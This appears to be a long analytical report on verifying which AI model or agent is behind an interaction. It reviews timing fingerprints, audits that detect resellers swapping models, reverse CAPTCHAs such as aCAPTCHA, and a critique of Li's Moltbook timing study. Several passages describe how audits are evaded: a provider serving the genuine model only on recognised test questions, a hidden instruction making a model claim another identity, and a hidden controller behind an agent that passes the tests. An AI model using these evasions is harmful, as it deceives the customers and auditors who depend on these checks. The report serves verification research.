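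In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested whether these gaps could identify a model. They wanted to detect, for example, a reseller that claims to offer its own advanced model but secretly forwards each question to a well-known company. They first tested 16 small open models, of 1 to 9 billion parameters, on one computer. On the same graphics card, each model's timing was steady, and the average gap ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for the smallest Llama model to 9.9 milliseconds for the largest Gemma model. The gaps were about ten times as long on the computer's main processor, so a model's timing depends heavily on its hardware.

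When Alhazbi and colleagues put the models in Qatar and the client in Sweden, the timing differences between models became much harder to see. The average gap between packets rose to between 57 and 176 milliseconds, with standard deviations of 100 to 306 milliseconds. Jitter alone wouldn't raise the average, so each packet was probably carrying many tokens. The researchers concluded that simple timing comparisons were likely to be impractical over the internet. They instead trained a neural network on 36 features of the traffic, including packet sizes and times. It recognised most of the small models well, though it often confused Phi models with one another.

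The researchers then trained a classifier on about 3,000 seconds of traffic from each of ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They measured its performance with a weighted F1 score, which combines how often the classifier is right when it names a model with what share of that model's samples it finds. The score was 85% on a different day, 74% from a different country and 71% through a virtual private network, which sends traffic through an extra server.

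These results are far better than guessing among ten models, but they would be weak grounds for an accusation. Suppose one reseller in twenty swaps models, and a classifier flags 85% of those resellers and 15% of the honest ones. A flag would raise the probability that a reseller had swapped models from 5% to only 23%. Repeating the test might not help much, because a connection that distorts the rhythm once may do so every time.

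A larger study got better results under easier conditions. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models on their own server and recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations. Their classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time, but it relied mostly on features other than timing. In a smaller test, it was 95.7% accurate with all the features and 66.5% accurate with the timing features alone. Removing the timing features did not change the average accuracy, although some of the remaining features still measured the length and spacing of packet bursts. Burst size was the most informative feature.

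Pouryousef and colleagues interpret the pattern as a fingerprint of the whole serving system rather than of the model's architecture. Their classifier could distinguish two models built on the same base, because further training had changed how one of them wrote. It most often confused two models with different architectures. Its accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when the researchers added instructions before and after the prompts, and to between 75% and 88.8% when they changed the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

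Other work shows how much timing depends on the task. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024), an observer of encrypted traffic could tell with 94.7% accuracy whether a user had asked GPT-3.5 for the first 50 numbers or for 50 random ones. According to *Whisper Leak* (2025), speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up models, can make the timing depend on the text being written. *TraceLab* (2026) found median speeds of 46.8 tokens a second for Claude and 33.9 for OpenAI's Codex when they worked as coding agents, but speeds varied widely from step to step, so a wholesaler who saw 40 tokens a second would have learned little about which agent it was dealing with.

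In both fingerprinting studies, the classifier also chose from a list of known models. If a hidden model isn't on the list, the classifier picks the listed model that most resembles it. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) attempts the harder task of inferring an unfamiliar model's architecture, and uses timing only as an auxiliary signal.

### When the answer arrives all at once

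A more basic problem for the wholesaler is that the buying agent doesn't stream. The model in Virginia may send its tokens to Frankfurt one by one, but the Frankfurt computer waits for the complete answer before sending it on as a single message. The wholesaler can therefore record only one arrival time and can't measure the gaps between tokens.

Alhazbi and colleagues assume that a dishonest reseller will not alter the timing of its output, because delays would annoy its customers. That is plausible for a chatbot, where people watch the words appear, but much less so for an agent that sends orders or emails, which nobody expects to see one word at a time.

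Streaming services may also hide the rhythm of their output to protect users' privacy. The patterns that identify a model can reveal what its users are asking about, so security researchers treat them as a leak. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) quotes one group that proposes padding packets and sending tokens in batches. Either measure would remove some of the evidence used to fingerprint a model, so a blurred rhythm isn't a sign of dishonesty.

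### Has the provider swapped the model?

An auditor can examine the answers instead of their timing. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of detecting a provider that charges for one model but runs a cheaper one. The substitute might be a smaller model or a quantized version of the promised one, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and computing time.

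In earlier work, software that recognises a model's writing style was about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart and 80% accurate for larger and smaller versions of the same model. But when Cai and colleagues used it to distinguish four models from their quantized versions, it was about 50% accurate, no better than chance. Asking a model for its name didn't help either. Models could rarely state their size correctly or whether they were quantized, and a hidden instruction to claim another identity usually worked.

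Another test collects many answers to the same prompts from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. On the smaller models, it detected quantization less than 20% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%, so an alarm was less than four times as likely with a quantized model as with the original.

The probabilities a model assigns to each token give stronger evidence, but several providers, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service, didn't supply them in March 2025. A provider can also recognise common test questions and use the genuine model only for those. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest trusted hardware as a possible way to prove which model answered, but this raises the problems of attestation again.

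Auditors have since found better questions. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, repeatedly asks models in four languages for something trivial, such as a random number between 1 and 100. The distribution of one-word answers differs between models, so it works as a fingerprint. In Bruckner's tests, one company's own-brand flagship model gave answers indistinguishable from those of Qwen, an openly available model. This method works on one-token answers, where token timing can't be used because there are no gaps between tokens to measure.

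*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) applies a similar idea to resellers that pass requests on to other companies' models. Its test covers 16 models from ten families. It also estimates what share of requests a reseller sends to a substitute, which is useful because the reseller may swap the model only some of the time.

All these audits compare a service with a reference copy under known settings. The wholesaler could ask the buying agent for random numbers, but the agent's instructions, which the wholesaler hasn't seen, could change its answers. The firm could also use one model for conversation and another for choosing goods, without meaning to deceive anyone, and an audit of the conversation model wouldn't show which model chooses the goods.

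### Who wrote the prompt?

Each method supports some of the three claims, and only under certain conditions:

| Method | This chip answered | This model ran on it | Nothing else shaped the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance bounding | Yes, if nobody has copied its key | No | No |
| Remote attestation alone | A genuine chip did, but perhaps in another machine | Yes, if the hashes cover the weights and the key is secret | No |
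| Attestation with a distance check (ProximiTEE) | Yes, if nobody tampers with the hardware | Yes, under the same conditions | No |
| Timed software attestation | Yes, if its speed is known and it has no outside help | Only if the checksum covers the model | No |
| Token timing | No | Suggests the closest match on a list | No |
| Audits of answers | No | Shows whether the answers fit the promised model | No |

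The last column would stay the same even if the technology were perfect. Suppose nobody could extract a key or relay a statement, and the wholesaler knew for certain that the declared model, on the declared chip, had written "We'll take the cheaper olive oil." The employee in Lisbon might still have put that decision in the prompt a minute earlier, or the prompt might have contained a different model's answer with an instruction to repeat it.

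Attested software could also sign a record of everything the model read, including web pages and the results of its tools. If the firm agreed to disclose that record, the wholesaler might find the instruction to refuse any price above £900 and favour one supplier. That would be much better evidence than any timing measurement. But the signature would cover only the words of the instruction, so it would not show whether the catering firm's buyer or a rival's employee had typed them.

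## Can a time limit show that no human took part?

The wholesaler could try to detect a person writing the buying agent's replies by setting a task that takes a model a few seconds and a person a few minutes, and rejecting any late answer. Programmers call this a reverse CAPTCHA, because websites use an ordinary CAPTCHA, a puzzle of distorted letters or street photographs, to let people in and keep programs out.

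Services that want only agents as users could use such a test. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACAPTCHA* that platforms such as Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had no way to check that their users were agents.

### Hashes in half a second

By early 2026 several reverse CAPTCHAs were available, and most relied almost entirely on speed. Clawptcha gives the visitor 100 milliseconds to click a button after it appears, and its stated average for human reaction time is 250 milliseconds. Humanproof's *Reverse CAPTCHA API* allows 3 seconds for a calculation. BOTCHA requires the visitor to compute five hashes, the kind of fingerprint a TPM records, within half a second.

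These limits do exclude a person working by hand, because nobody can compute a hash on paper in half a second. Even a simple choice takes people 350 to 384 milliseconds, according to research that Xu and colleagues cite, and each doubling of the number of options adds about 150 milliseconds.

But none of these tasks needs a model either. Xu and colleagues examined several such tests, which included computing hashes, listing prime numbers and writing text whose character codes add up to a given total. They object that a ten-line script could solve any of them, so a pass shows only that the visitor is automated. A person can start a script as easily as an agent can. An automated review on ClawHub, a registry of add-ons for agents, recommends treating the results of one of these puzzles as "playful or advisory". However, BOTCHA's standard test also includes three questions meant for language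 models.

Browser Use, a company whose software lets agents operate web browsers, tried to stop scripts with a puzzle that required some understanding of language. According to Secilmis's *Prove You Are a Robot*, the server picked a maths problem and a language at random, wrote every number as a word in that language, and scattered capitals, symbols and gaps through the text. The agent had to answer before the challenge expired. In the published example, the numbers are in Toki Pona, an invented language. Two trains 100 miles apart approach each other at a combined 118 miles an hour, and the task is to find how far a bird flies if it goes back and forth between them at 116 miles an hour until they meet. The trains meet after 100/118 of an hour, so the bird covers 11,600/118 miles, or about 98.3.

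The puzzle was easier for people than it looked. In *Prove you are a robot*, a thread on the programming forum Hacker News, one reader described working through a version with Chinese numerals, with a little help from an agent. Another guessed that over 100 million people could read such a version as a slightly jumbled maths problem. A third pointed out that once an agent had obtained its access key, the agent's owner could use the key too. lukasec, who created the experiment, replied that this was fine because the puzzle was meant to stop scripts from collecting free keys, and people could sign up in the ordinary way anyway.

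By August 2026 Browser Use had retired the experiment. The company now tells customers to create a key and give it to their agent, so a person does the step that the puzzle was meant to reserve for agents.

### Three capabilities, three rounds

Xu and colleagues published aCAPTCHA in March 2026 as a test that would exclude both people and scripts. They begin by defining an agent in terms of three capabilities that an outsider can check:

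- **Action:** it can do things in its environment, such as sending requests to a website.
- **Reasoning:** it can understand text, draw inferences and plan.
- **Memory:** it can keep information from one exchange to the next.

A script can act and remember but can't reason about unfamiliar text, while a language model on its own can reason but can't act. People can act, remember and reason, but slowly. Xu and colleagues therefore count a capability only if the visitor can use it within a time budget, and by that standard a person has none of the three.

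The verifier then runs three linked rounds:

1. The visitor receives a dense technical report and a question about it, works out the answer and submits it over the web. This takes action and reasoning.
2. A second report refers to the first only indirectly, with phrases such as "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous", and may overturn its conclusion. The visitor now has to remember the first round as well.
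3. A third report refers back to both of the others.

A wrong or late answer in any round ends the session. The reports deal with biochemistry, cybersecurity, clinical trials, food safety or financial markets. Each report spreads the relevant facts over several paragraphs, describes all the candidate answers in similarly positive terms, and includes an early conclusion that later paragraphs revise. These features are meant to defeat keyword searches. Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 20 sets of three reports, with three questions for each report. That gives 27 combinations of questions per set and 540 in total. Every answer is a name, number or label of at most 20 characters, so the server can check it by simple comparison.

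Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that the test is sound, meaning it rejects anything that isn't an agent. They assume that a visitor who lacks one of the capabilities will almost never solve the challenge in time, and conclude that such a visitor will almost never pass. This conclusion nearly restates the assumption, so the case for the test depends on how long agents and people actually take to solve the challenge.

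### The time budget

The budget has to be longer than an agent needs and shorter than a person needs. Xu and colleagues calculate a minimum human time by adding up the time for reading, deciding and typing:

T_human ≥ L / R_read + T_decide + A / R_type.

L and A are the lengths of the report and the answer in tokens. The reading speed, R_read, is set at 5 tokens a second, the typing speed, R_type, at 0.9 tokens a second, and the time for one decision, T_decide, at 0.35 seconds. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a person working at these speeds reads about 225 words a minute and types about 40.

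The reports average 682 tokens and the answers have at most 10. For an average report the minimum is

682 / 5 + 0.35 + 10 / 0.9 = 136.4 + 0.35 + 11.1 ≈ 148 seconds.

The shortest report has 352 tokens, which gives

352 / 5 + 0.35 + 10 / 0.9 = 70.4 + 0.35 + 11.1 ≈ 82 seconds.

Reading accounts for most of the total in both cases. A language model reads the whole report in a single pass, usually in less than a second, and then needs 20 to 50 milliseconds for each token it writes. Xu and colleagues set the time limit at 15 seconds a round, after subtracting the network delay. Even the shortest report should take a person more than five times as long.

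### The trial

Xu and colleagues tried the test on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it a description of the task and the server's address, but no purpose-built software. Across 20 sessions and 47 rounds, Claude Code's median time was 7.1 seconds, about a twentieth of the 148 seconds calculated for a person.

In 18 of the 20 sessions, the agent stayed within 15 seconds in every round it played. Xu and colleagues report this as a 90% pass rate, but it covers only the times, not whether the answers were right. Twenty complete sessions would have had 60 rounds, but only 47 were played, so at most 13 sessions reached the third round. At least seven ended early, some of them because of wrong answers. The agent therefore passed the whole test in at most 65% of sessions, which doesn't fit well with the statement that it completes the protocol "reliably".

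Newer models probably do better. In October 2026, two of the same researchers published a follow-up, *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026), in which eight small, fast models answered 96.5% of similar questions correctly. A model with that accuracy would get three independent questions right about 90% of the time. The follow-up also tested two simple scripts, which scored 21% and 4%. The March study had ruled out scripts by definition, without testing any. Even the better script would get three independent questions right only about 1% of the time.

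No people took the test in March. The human times come from a computer simulation of 500 attempts, with a median of about 250 seconds and a minimum of about 80. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a trial with volunteers would better support the time budget.

### Average readers and fast readers

Xu and colleagues call their 148 seconds "a strict lower bound", but they base it on the average person's reading speed. That speed comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults reading English non-fiction silently averaged 238 words a minute, and most read between 175 and 300. About half of readers are faster than this average, so a time based on it can't be a lower bound for everyone.

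The simulation doesn't solve this problem. Its 500 imaginary readers have a range of speeds, but the maximum is 5 tokens a second, or 225 words a minute, so even the fastest is a little slower than Brysbaert's average adult. One reason to choose low speeds is that technical prose takes longer to understand, but a time limit meant to exclude every human should allow for the fastest reader.

Brysbaert reviews some much higher speeds. In a 1901 experiment, students who read a novel as fast as they could while still following the story managed 493 words a minute. Another researcher put skimming for ideas at 450 and scanning for particular words at 650. Brysbaert also cites a review which found that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. *Does reading speed matter?* gives a laboratory record of about 800, reached when words appeared one at a time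 in the same spot so that readers' eyes didn't have to move.

At three quarters of a word per token, the shortest report has about 264 words and the average one about 512. Reading alone would take this long:

| Reading speed | Shortest report | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| 238 words a minute (average adult) | 67 seconds | 129 seconds |
| 300 (top of the usual range) | 53 seconds | 102 seconds |
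| 493 (students reading as fast as they could) | 32 seconds | 62 seconds |
| 800 (laboratory record) | 20 seconds | 38 seconds |

Even at the record reading speed, a person still could not read the shortest report within the 15-second budget, let alone think and type. Chemical names and codes take several tokens each, so the real reports may have somewhat fewer words than estimated here, but anyone reading at an ordinary pace would still need well over 15 seconds.

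A longer budget would be riskier than Xu and colleagues suggest. They consider anything from 16 to 89 seconds workable, because fewer than 5% of people in their simulation finish within 89 seconds. But somebody who reads at 493 words a minute could finish an average report in 62 seconds and have 27 left to decide and type. An operator who relied on the simulation and chose 80 seconds to accommodate slow agents might also let in some fast human readers.

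People also don't have to read every word. The visitor sees the question together with the report, so someone looking for one number would scan for it. The facts are scattered through the reports, which makes scanning harder, but nobody has measured how much time scanning would save.

### A solver and a controller

So a correct answer within 15 seconds is strong evidence that no person read the report from start to finish and typed the answer. Xu and colleagues make the stronger claim that if a person takes part in "any link of the challenge chain", the delay will push the total over the time limit. Their formula doesn't support this, because it describes a person who does all the reading and typing.

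Suppose the wholesaler sends the buying agent a long offer and wants a reply within 15 seconds. The catering firm's model reads the offer and sends the employee in Lisbon a ten-word question about whether to take the cheaper olive oil. Ten words are about 13 tokens. Xu and colleagues' formula gives about 4 seconds for the employee to read them, decide and type a one-token reply. If the model needs 7.1 seconds for everything else, the wholesaler gets an answer after about 11 seconds, within the limit, even though the employee made the only decision that matters.

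A time limit short enough to exclude the employee who makes a quick choice would also exclude many honest agents, and no limit could exclude an instruction that the model already has.

Xu and colleagues come close to conceding this. They say their design can't exclude a human attacker whose tools meet all three requirements within the time limit. They also say that a model that handles the whole challenge without help is an agent by definition. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it means that a pass shows who solved the puzzle but not who controls the solver.

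Passing is therefore very strong evidence that no human answered the questions, but, like passing a distance check, it is no evidence against a hidden controller. The employee in Lisbon would let the model answer the questions about enzymes and keep choosing the goods.

Xu and Li's *Proof-of-Agentness*, from October, has a more modest goal. It looks for evidence that a model takes part in an interaction, and is meant to stop cheap scripts that flood a service with requests. The test has no time limit for excluding people. A person who uses a model to answer has met the requirement and paid for the computing, which is the test's purpose. The claim that a model took part is easier to defend than the claim that no human did.

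### After the test

An entry test also covers only the moment of entry. BOTCHA gives a successful agent an access token that lasts an hour and a link that the agent can pass to "your human", who clicks it and gets access through a browser. A registered agent can skip the challenge in later sessions, and one way to do this requires a person's approval only once every 90 days. Humanproof's tokens last 24 hours. These features are sensible for services that want to welcome agents and their owners, but a wholesaler who sees a valid token learns only that something passed the test earlier.

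BOTCHA can also tie a token to an internet address, which makes it harder for one machine to pass the test for another. But a person can still type on the machine that earned the token, or connect to it from elsewhere. Xu and Li describe a similar problem, in which a client uses a model to pass the check and a script for everything afterwards, so that one pass covers many actions.

The obvious remedy is to test more often, but that would slow honest agents down and make them use more tokens. Xu and Li's checks used an average of 1,647 tokens each and took a median of 1.4 seconds for the fastest model and 6.1 seconds for the slowest. In a separate experiment, they had agents shop on a test website, where a typical visit involved 10 or 11 requests over 44 seconds. A check before every request would use about 17,000 tokens per visit. It would add roughly 15 seconds for the fastest model and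 over a minute for the slowest, more than doubling the length of the slowest model's visit.

Each check is also another chance for an honest agent to fail. Claude Code went over the time limit in 2 of its 20 sessions. If an agent had an independent 10% risk of failing each hourly check, it would pass every check for a full day only 8% of the time. The service could allow a second attempt, but then everyone else would get one too.

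Xu and colleagues acknowledge that agents with smaller models or slower connections may miss the deadline despite having all three capabilities. More capable models can also miss it because they may spend longer reasoning, so the wholesaler might reject a careful agent and accept a hasty one. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that one of Anthropic's most powerful models went over the same images in an ordinary CAPTCHA so many times that the challenge expired.

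Agents are also sometimes slower than people. On Xu and Li's shopping site, the typical gap between requests was 3.2 seconds for an agent and 0.6 seconds for a human volunteer, because the agents had to consult a model before each step while the people just clicked. A time limit separates agents from people only when the task involves a lot of reading or writing, and many of an agent's actions involve little of either.

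The wholesaler could drop the puzzles and time the agent's replies to actual offers instead. Every offer would be long and new, and the agent would have 15 seconds to accept or refuse it with reasons that referred to the details. This would be better than an entry test because it would show that no person had read each offer in full and written the reply. But a person could still make a quick choice or have instructed the agent beforehand. The limit would also shut out any operator who has a person read and approve large orders before the agent commits to them, a safeguard many customers would want.

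## Can the rhythm of an agent's activity reveal a human operator?

A timed entry test covers a few seconds of an agent's work, but someone who deals with the agent for weeks also builds up a record of when it acted. If a person occasionally steps in, the disruption to the agent's routine might be visible in that record. Researchers have looked for such disruptions on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents.

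### A network for agents

Moltbook opened at the end of January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and themed sub-forums, but its rules admit only AI agents. Zhang, Mei and colleagues report in *Agents in the Wild* that it grew from 149 agents to 27,269 within days. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* that the site displayed a far higher number of registered agents on 2 February, about 1.6 million, but that only 20,894 of them had ever posted.

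Agents on Moltbook discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reported that these conversations had gone viral and that researchers saw the site as a warning about an emerging "agent internet".

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that people can install on their own computers. The owner describes the agent's personality in one file, and Moltbook supplies a second file with instructions for using the site and suggested topics. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent at set intervals. The agent then reads the site, decides whether to post and goes dormant again. A separate mechanism lets it reply immediately when another agent mentions it.

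Officially, people on Moltbook can only watch and configure their agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes this is true and describes the site as having no human users "in the interaction loop". But the security company Wiz had already found the site's database open to anyone, with about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media had reported that the flaw let people post directly as any agent. Owners could also interfere without the flaw by telling their own agents what to post.

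### Measuring an uneven rhythm

The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between actions divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare an agent that posts every half hour with one that posts twice a day.

Suppose two agents each post six times in 20 hours. The first agent's posts are 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours apart, and the second's are 0.1, 0.3, 12.0, 0.2 and 7.4 hours apart. The average gap is 4 hours for both. The first agent's gaps have a standard deviation of 0.14 hours, so their coefficient of variation is 0.14 / 4, or about 0.04. The second agent's gaps have a standard deviation of 4.88 hours, so their coefficient is 1.22.

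The coefficient of variation of the gaps between an agent's posts is their standard deviation divided by their mean. It is 0 if the agent posts at perfectly regular intervals, and about 1 if the agent is equally likely to post at any moment, however long ago it last posted. Values well above 1 come from bursts of activity separated by long silences, a pattern that earlier research on social media associated with people.

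### Li's study

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) is the largest attempt to use this measure on agents. Li collected 226,938 posts made by 55,932 agents between Moltbook's launch and 10 February. Li reasoned that an agent on its heartbeat posts at fairly even intervals, and that a person breaks this rhythm because they can prompt the agent at any time. Li excluded comments, since agents often write them in reaction to others, and also excluded the 82% of agents with fewer than five posts, which left 9,838.

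| Coefficient of variation | Li's label | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li reads a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. By that standard, 15.3% of the classifiable authors were autonomous and 54.8% were human-influenced.

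Li then searched for the earliest post or comment on each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous. The first authors on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all had coefficients above 1.0. The first author of an anti-human post scored 0.88, in the mixed range. The first authors on the other two themes, a secret language for agents and the phrase "my human", had posted too little to classify. No theme came from a clearly autonomous author, and Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

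That may be true, but four classifiable authors are too few to establish it. Four authors picked at random from the 9,838 would have a 51% chance of including none who scored below 0.5, and a 39% chance of including at least three who scored above 1.0. The result is about what one would expect if rhythm were unrelated to who started a theme.

The search also finds the first author to use a keyword, who may not be the person who started the trend. Li's keywords for consciousness include "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. A language model can easily produce such a post, though Li thought its sophistication pointed to careful human writing. Li accepts a simpler explanation for the "my human" theme, which is that Moltbook suggested in its own file that agents share something they had "helped your human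 with today".

### When clockwork looks random

The heartbeat fixes when an agent checks the site, but the agent doesn't post at every check. Suppose it posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then

√(1 − p).

An agent that posts at three out of four checks scores 0.5, which is Li's threshold for autonomy. One that posts at half of its checks scores 0.71, and one that posts at a quarter scores 0.87. All three run on a perfectly regular timer without human intervention, but the last two would be classified as mixed.

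Most agents on Moltbook probably posted less often than that. Li's figures imply about four posts per author over two weeks, and an agent with a four-hour heartbeat checks in 84 times in that period. An agent that posts at one check in twenty scores 0.97, which is close to random timing, and some such agents could score above 1.0 by chance.

The heartbeat's length is also uncertain. Li gives a minimum of four hours, citing Moltbook's file. Luo and colleagues, who examined OpenClaw's code and documentation, give a default of 30 minutes, which owners can change. If an agent checks every half hour and posts every four hours on average, it posts at one check in eight on average and scores 0.94.

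Small samples add errors in the other direction. An author with five posts has only four gaps, and four random gaps can look evenly spaced by chance. If timing were purely random, between 13% and 20% of such authors would score below 0.5, depending on which of the two standard formulas for the standard deviation Li used. Four gaps also can't give a score above 2, so nobody with exactly five posts could have been classed as "very irregular". The chance of a misleading score shrinks as the number of posts grows, but Li applied the same thresholds to everyone.

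The results also depend on how long the agents are observed. In an earlier analysis of about ten days, which included agents with only three posts, Li classed 26.5% as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. With the longer period and the five-post minimum, the figures became 15.3% and 54.8%. When Li moved the observation window through the data, the autonomous share ranged from 9.2% to 47.9%. Li attributes the changes partly to newly registered agents and partly to longer windows, which reveal more irregularity. Either way, a score describes an agent only over the period observed.

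### The shutdown as an experiment

Li's main evidence for the measure comes from a Moltbook shutdown. The site went offline after the security breach and reset every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had coefficients above 1.0, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that the measure separates human-run agents from autonomous ones.

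The comparison is weaker than it looks. The 36.9% comes from the shorter analysis, and the figure for the full two weeks is 54.8%. The reset also affected every agent, including those that ran purely on a schedule, so the first to return were those whose owners noticed quickly, and those owners didn't necessarily write the posts.

The shutdown could also have raised the scores by itself. An agent that posted both before and after it has one very long gap in its record. Li describes removing gaps of under a second but doesn't mention removing this one. If it stayed in, an agent that posted exactly every four hours for two weeks, except while the site was down, would score about 1.6 with a 68-hour shutdown and just over 1.0 with a 44-hour one. Either score would put it in the human-influenced group. Agents that joined after the restart, or never came back, would have no such gap, so the early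 returners would look more irregular than the other agents even if no person had prompted them.

Both lengths are relevant because Li's dates conflict. The paper gives the length as 44 hours, but its methods section gives a start of 17:35 on 31 January and an end of 13:25 on 3 February, which are almost 68 hours apart. The introduction gives the start date as 1 February, which would make the length 44 hours. Neither start fits Li's own data, which include comments from 2 February, or the data of Luo and colleagues, which include posts up to 2 February.

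Li reports that anti-human posts became rarer after the restart, by a factor of 3 in one analysis and 7 in the other, and argues that they had depended on human effort. Another possible explanation is that a joke from the site's first week had worn off by its second.

Other evidence of human influence gives the timing measure little support. The paper's abstract states that timing agrees with independent signs such as promotional content and throwaway owner accounts. In the shorter analysis, the agreement was weak. The share of agents whose owners had no followers on X rose from 18.3% among the most regular authors to 28.5% among the most irregular. In the longer analysis, Li found no significant association between timing and content, and the association with ownership was equally slight. This removes the corroboration but doesn't refute the timing measure, since the content test relied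 on simple pattern matching that could have missed real differences.

Li acknowledges having no posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous. Li went from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. The study was a reasonable first attempt at a hard problem, but the confident claims in its abstract go well beyond its evidence.

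### Regular machines and irregular events

Li's best evidence of human control involves very regular timing. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of the total in the first part of the study. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Nearly all the comments with usable timestamps were posted on one day, 5 February. Li infers that one person ran all four accounts with a script.

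That inference is plausible, though the timing would look the same if a small team had shared the script. It also treats tight spacing between these comments as a sign of manipulation, whereas Li treated even spacing between an author's posts as a sign of autonomy. Both readings can be right, because regular timing shows that a machine is doing the posting but not whose purpose it serves. After 5 February the four accounts almost stopped, and smaller operations with different timing took their place.

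Irregular timing is just as ambiguous, because many agents respond to events instead of acting on a schedule. The buying agent from Leeds replies when the wholesaler sends an offer. If the wholesaler sends three offers on Monday morning and none until Thursday, the agent's replies will come in a burst followed by a long silence. Its coefficient of variation will be high because the wholesaler's offers were irregular.

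Comparing each reply with the offer that prompted it would remove that effect but bring back the problems of timing a single answer.

### Two rules, two counts

Luo and colleagues needed to identify human-run agents for a different reason. They matched 10,659 agents with their owners' X accounts and compared the two on 43 features, including topics, political leanings, mood and writing style. Agents tended to resemble their own owners on 37 of these, though the correlations were small (median about 0.07). An agent would trivially resemble an owner who wrote its posts, so the researchers removed the likely cases and repeated the analysis.

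Their first rule looked for four warning signs in agents with at least three posts:

- fewer than 10% of posts between midnight and 8 a.m. US Eastern Time
- more than 12 hours of continuous inactivity
- an unusually uneven spread of posts from hour to hour
- more than 90% of posts at a weekend

The first rule flagged 942 agents (8.8%) as possibly human-controlled because they had three or more of these signs. The second rule, Li's threshold, excluded 2,142 agents (20.1%) whose coefficient of variation was above 1.0.

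Neither percentage estimates how many agents people were running. The coefficient could be calculated for only about 39% of the sample, so the second rule flagged roughly half of the agents it could be applied to, close to Li's 54.8%. The rest stayed in the sample by default. The first rule is also unreliable for short records. If an agent posts three times at random hours, the chance that no post falls in the overnight window is 30%. The data also covered only one week, from Tuesday 27 January to Monday 2 February, so an agent that joined on the Saturday might have posted almost entirely at the weekend without human involvement.

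Luo and colleagues also point out that posts were spread almost evenly around the clock, with 26.9% between midnight and 8 a.m. Eastern Time, compared with 33% for a perfectly even spread. They see this as evidence of automation. It is some evidence, but the figure combines agents whose owners may live in many time zones. When it is 3 a.m. in New York, it is 8 a.m. in London, so a large enough international group of people could also keep a website busy all night.

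Agents still resembled their owners after either exclusion. Of the 37 features, 36 remained significant under the first rule and 32 under the second. This supports the main finding, but it doesn't show that either rule works, because removing agents at random would also have preserved most of the correlations. The researchers call the true boundary between autonomous and human-controlled accounts unobservable.

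Luo and colleagues' main finding, that agents resemble their owners, suggests a further limit on what rhythm can reveal. The resemblance was about as strong among agents with no public description of their character, and the researchers think it probably comes from everyday use, in which an agent picks up its owner's language, interests and preferences. If so, an owner can influence what an agent posts without prompting any of its posts, and the timing of those posts won't show the influence.

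### Why the error rates need labelled cases

To turn a high coefficient into evidence, an investigator needs its likelihood ratio, which is the share of human-prompted agents that score above 1.0 divided by the share of unprompted agents that do. Li measured neither. The study provides only the overall share, 54.8%, and very different pairs of figures could produce it. Two invented cases show how different:

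| | The rule works well | The rule barely works |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that people prompt | 50% | 10% |
| Prompted agents that score above 1.0 | 95% | 60% |
| Unprompted agents that score above 1.0 | 14.6% | 54.2% |
| All agents that score above 1.0 | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Chance that an agent above 1.0 is a prompted one | 87% | 11% |

A high score would justify a serious accusation in the first case but would be almost useless in the second. More data of the same kind couldn't show which case holds, because another million posts would only make the 54.8% figure more precise.

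Labelled cases could show how well the score distinguishes prompted agents from unprompted ones. A researcher might run 200 agents, have people prompt half of them and leave the others alone, then count how many in each group score above 1.0. If 15 of the 100 unprompted agents did, the true rate would probably lie between about 9% and 23%. If 95% of the prompted agents did, the likelihood ratio would be between about 4 and 10. That range is wide, but it would show that the test has some value. Li recommends controlled experiments of this kind.

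The answer would hold only for similar agents. Error rates measured on agents that wake every four hours to browse a forum wouldn't apply to an agent that answers a wholesaler's offers.

### Human or AI behind a robot

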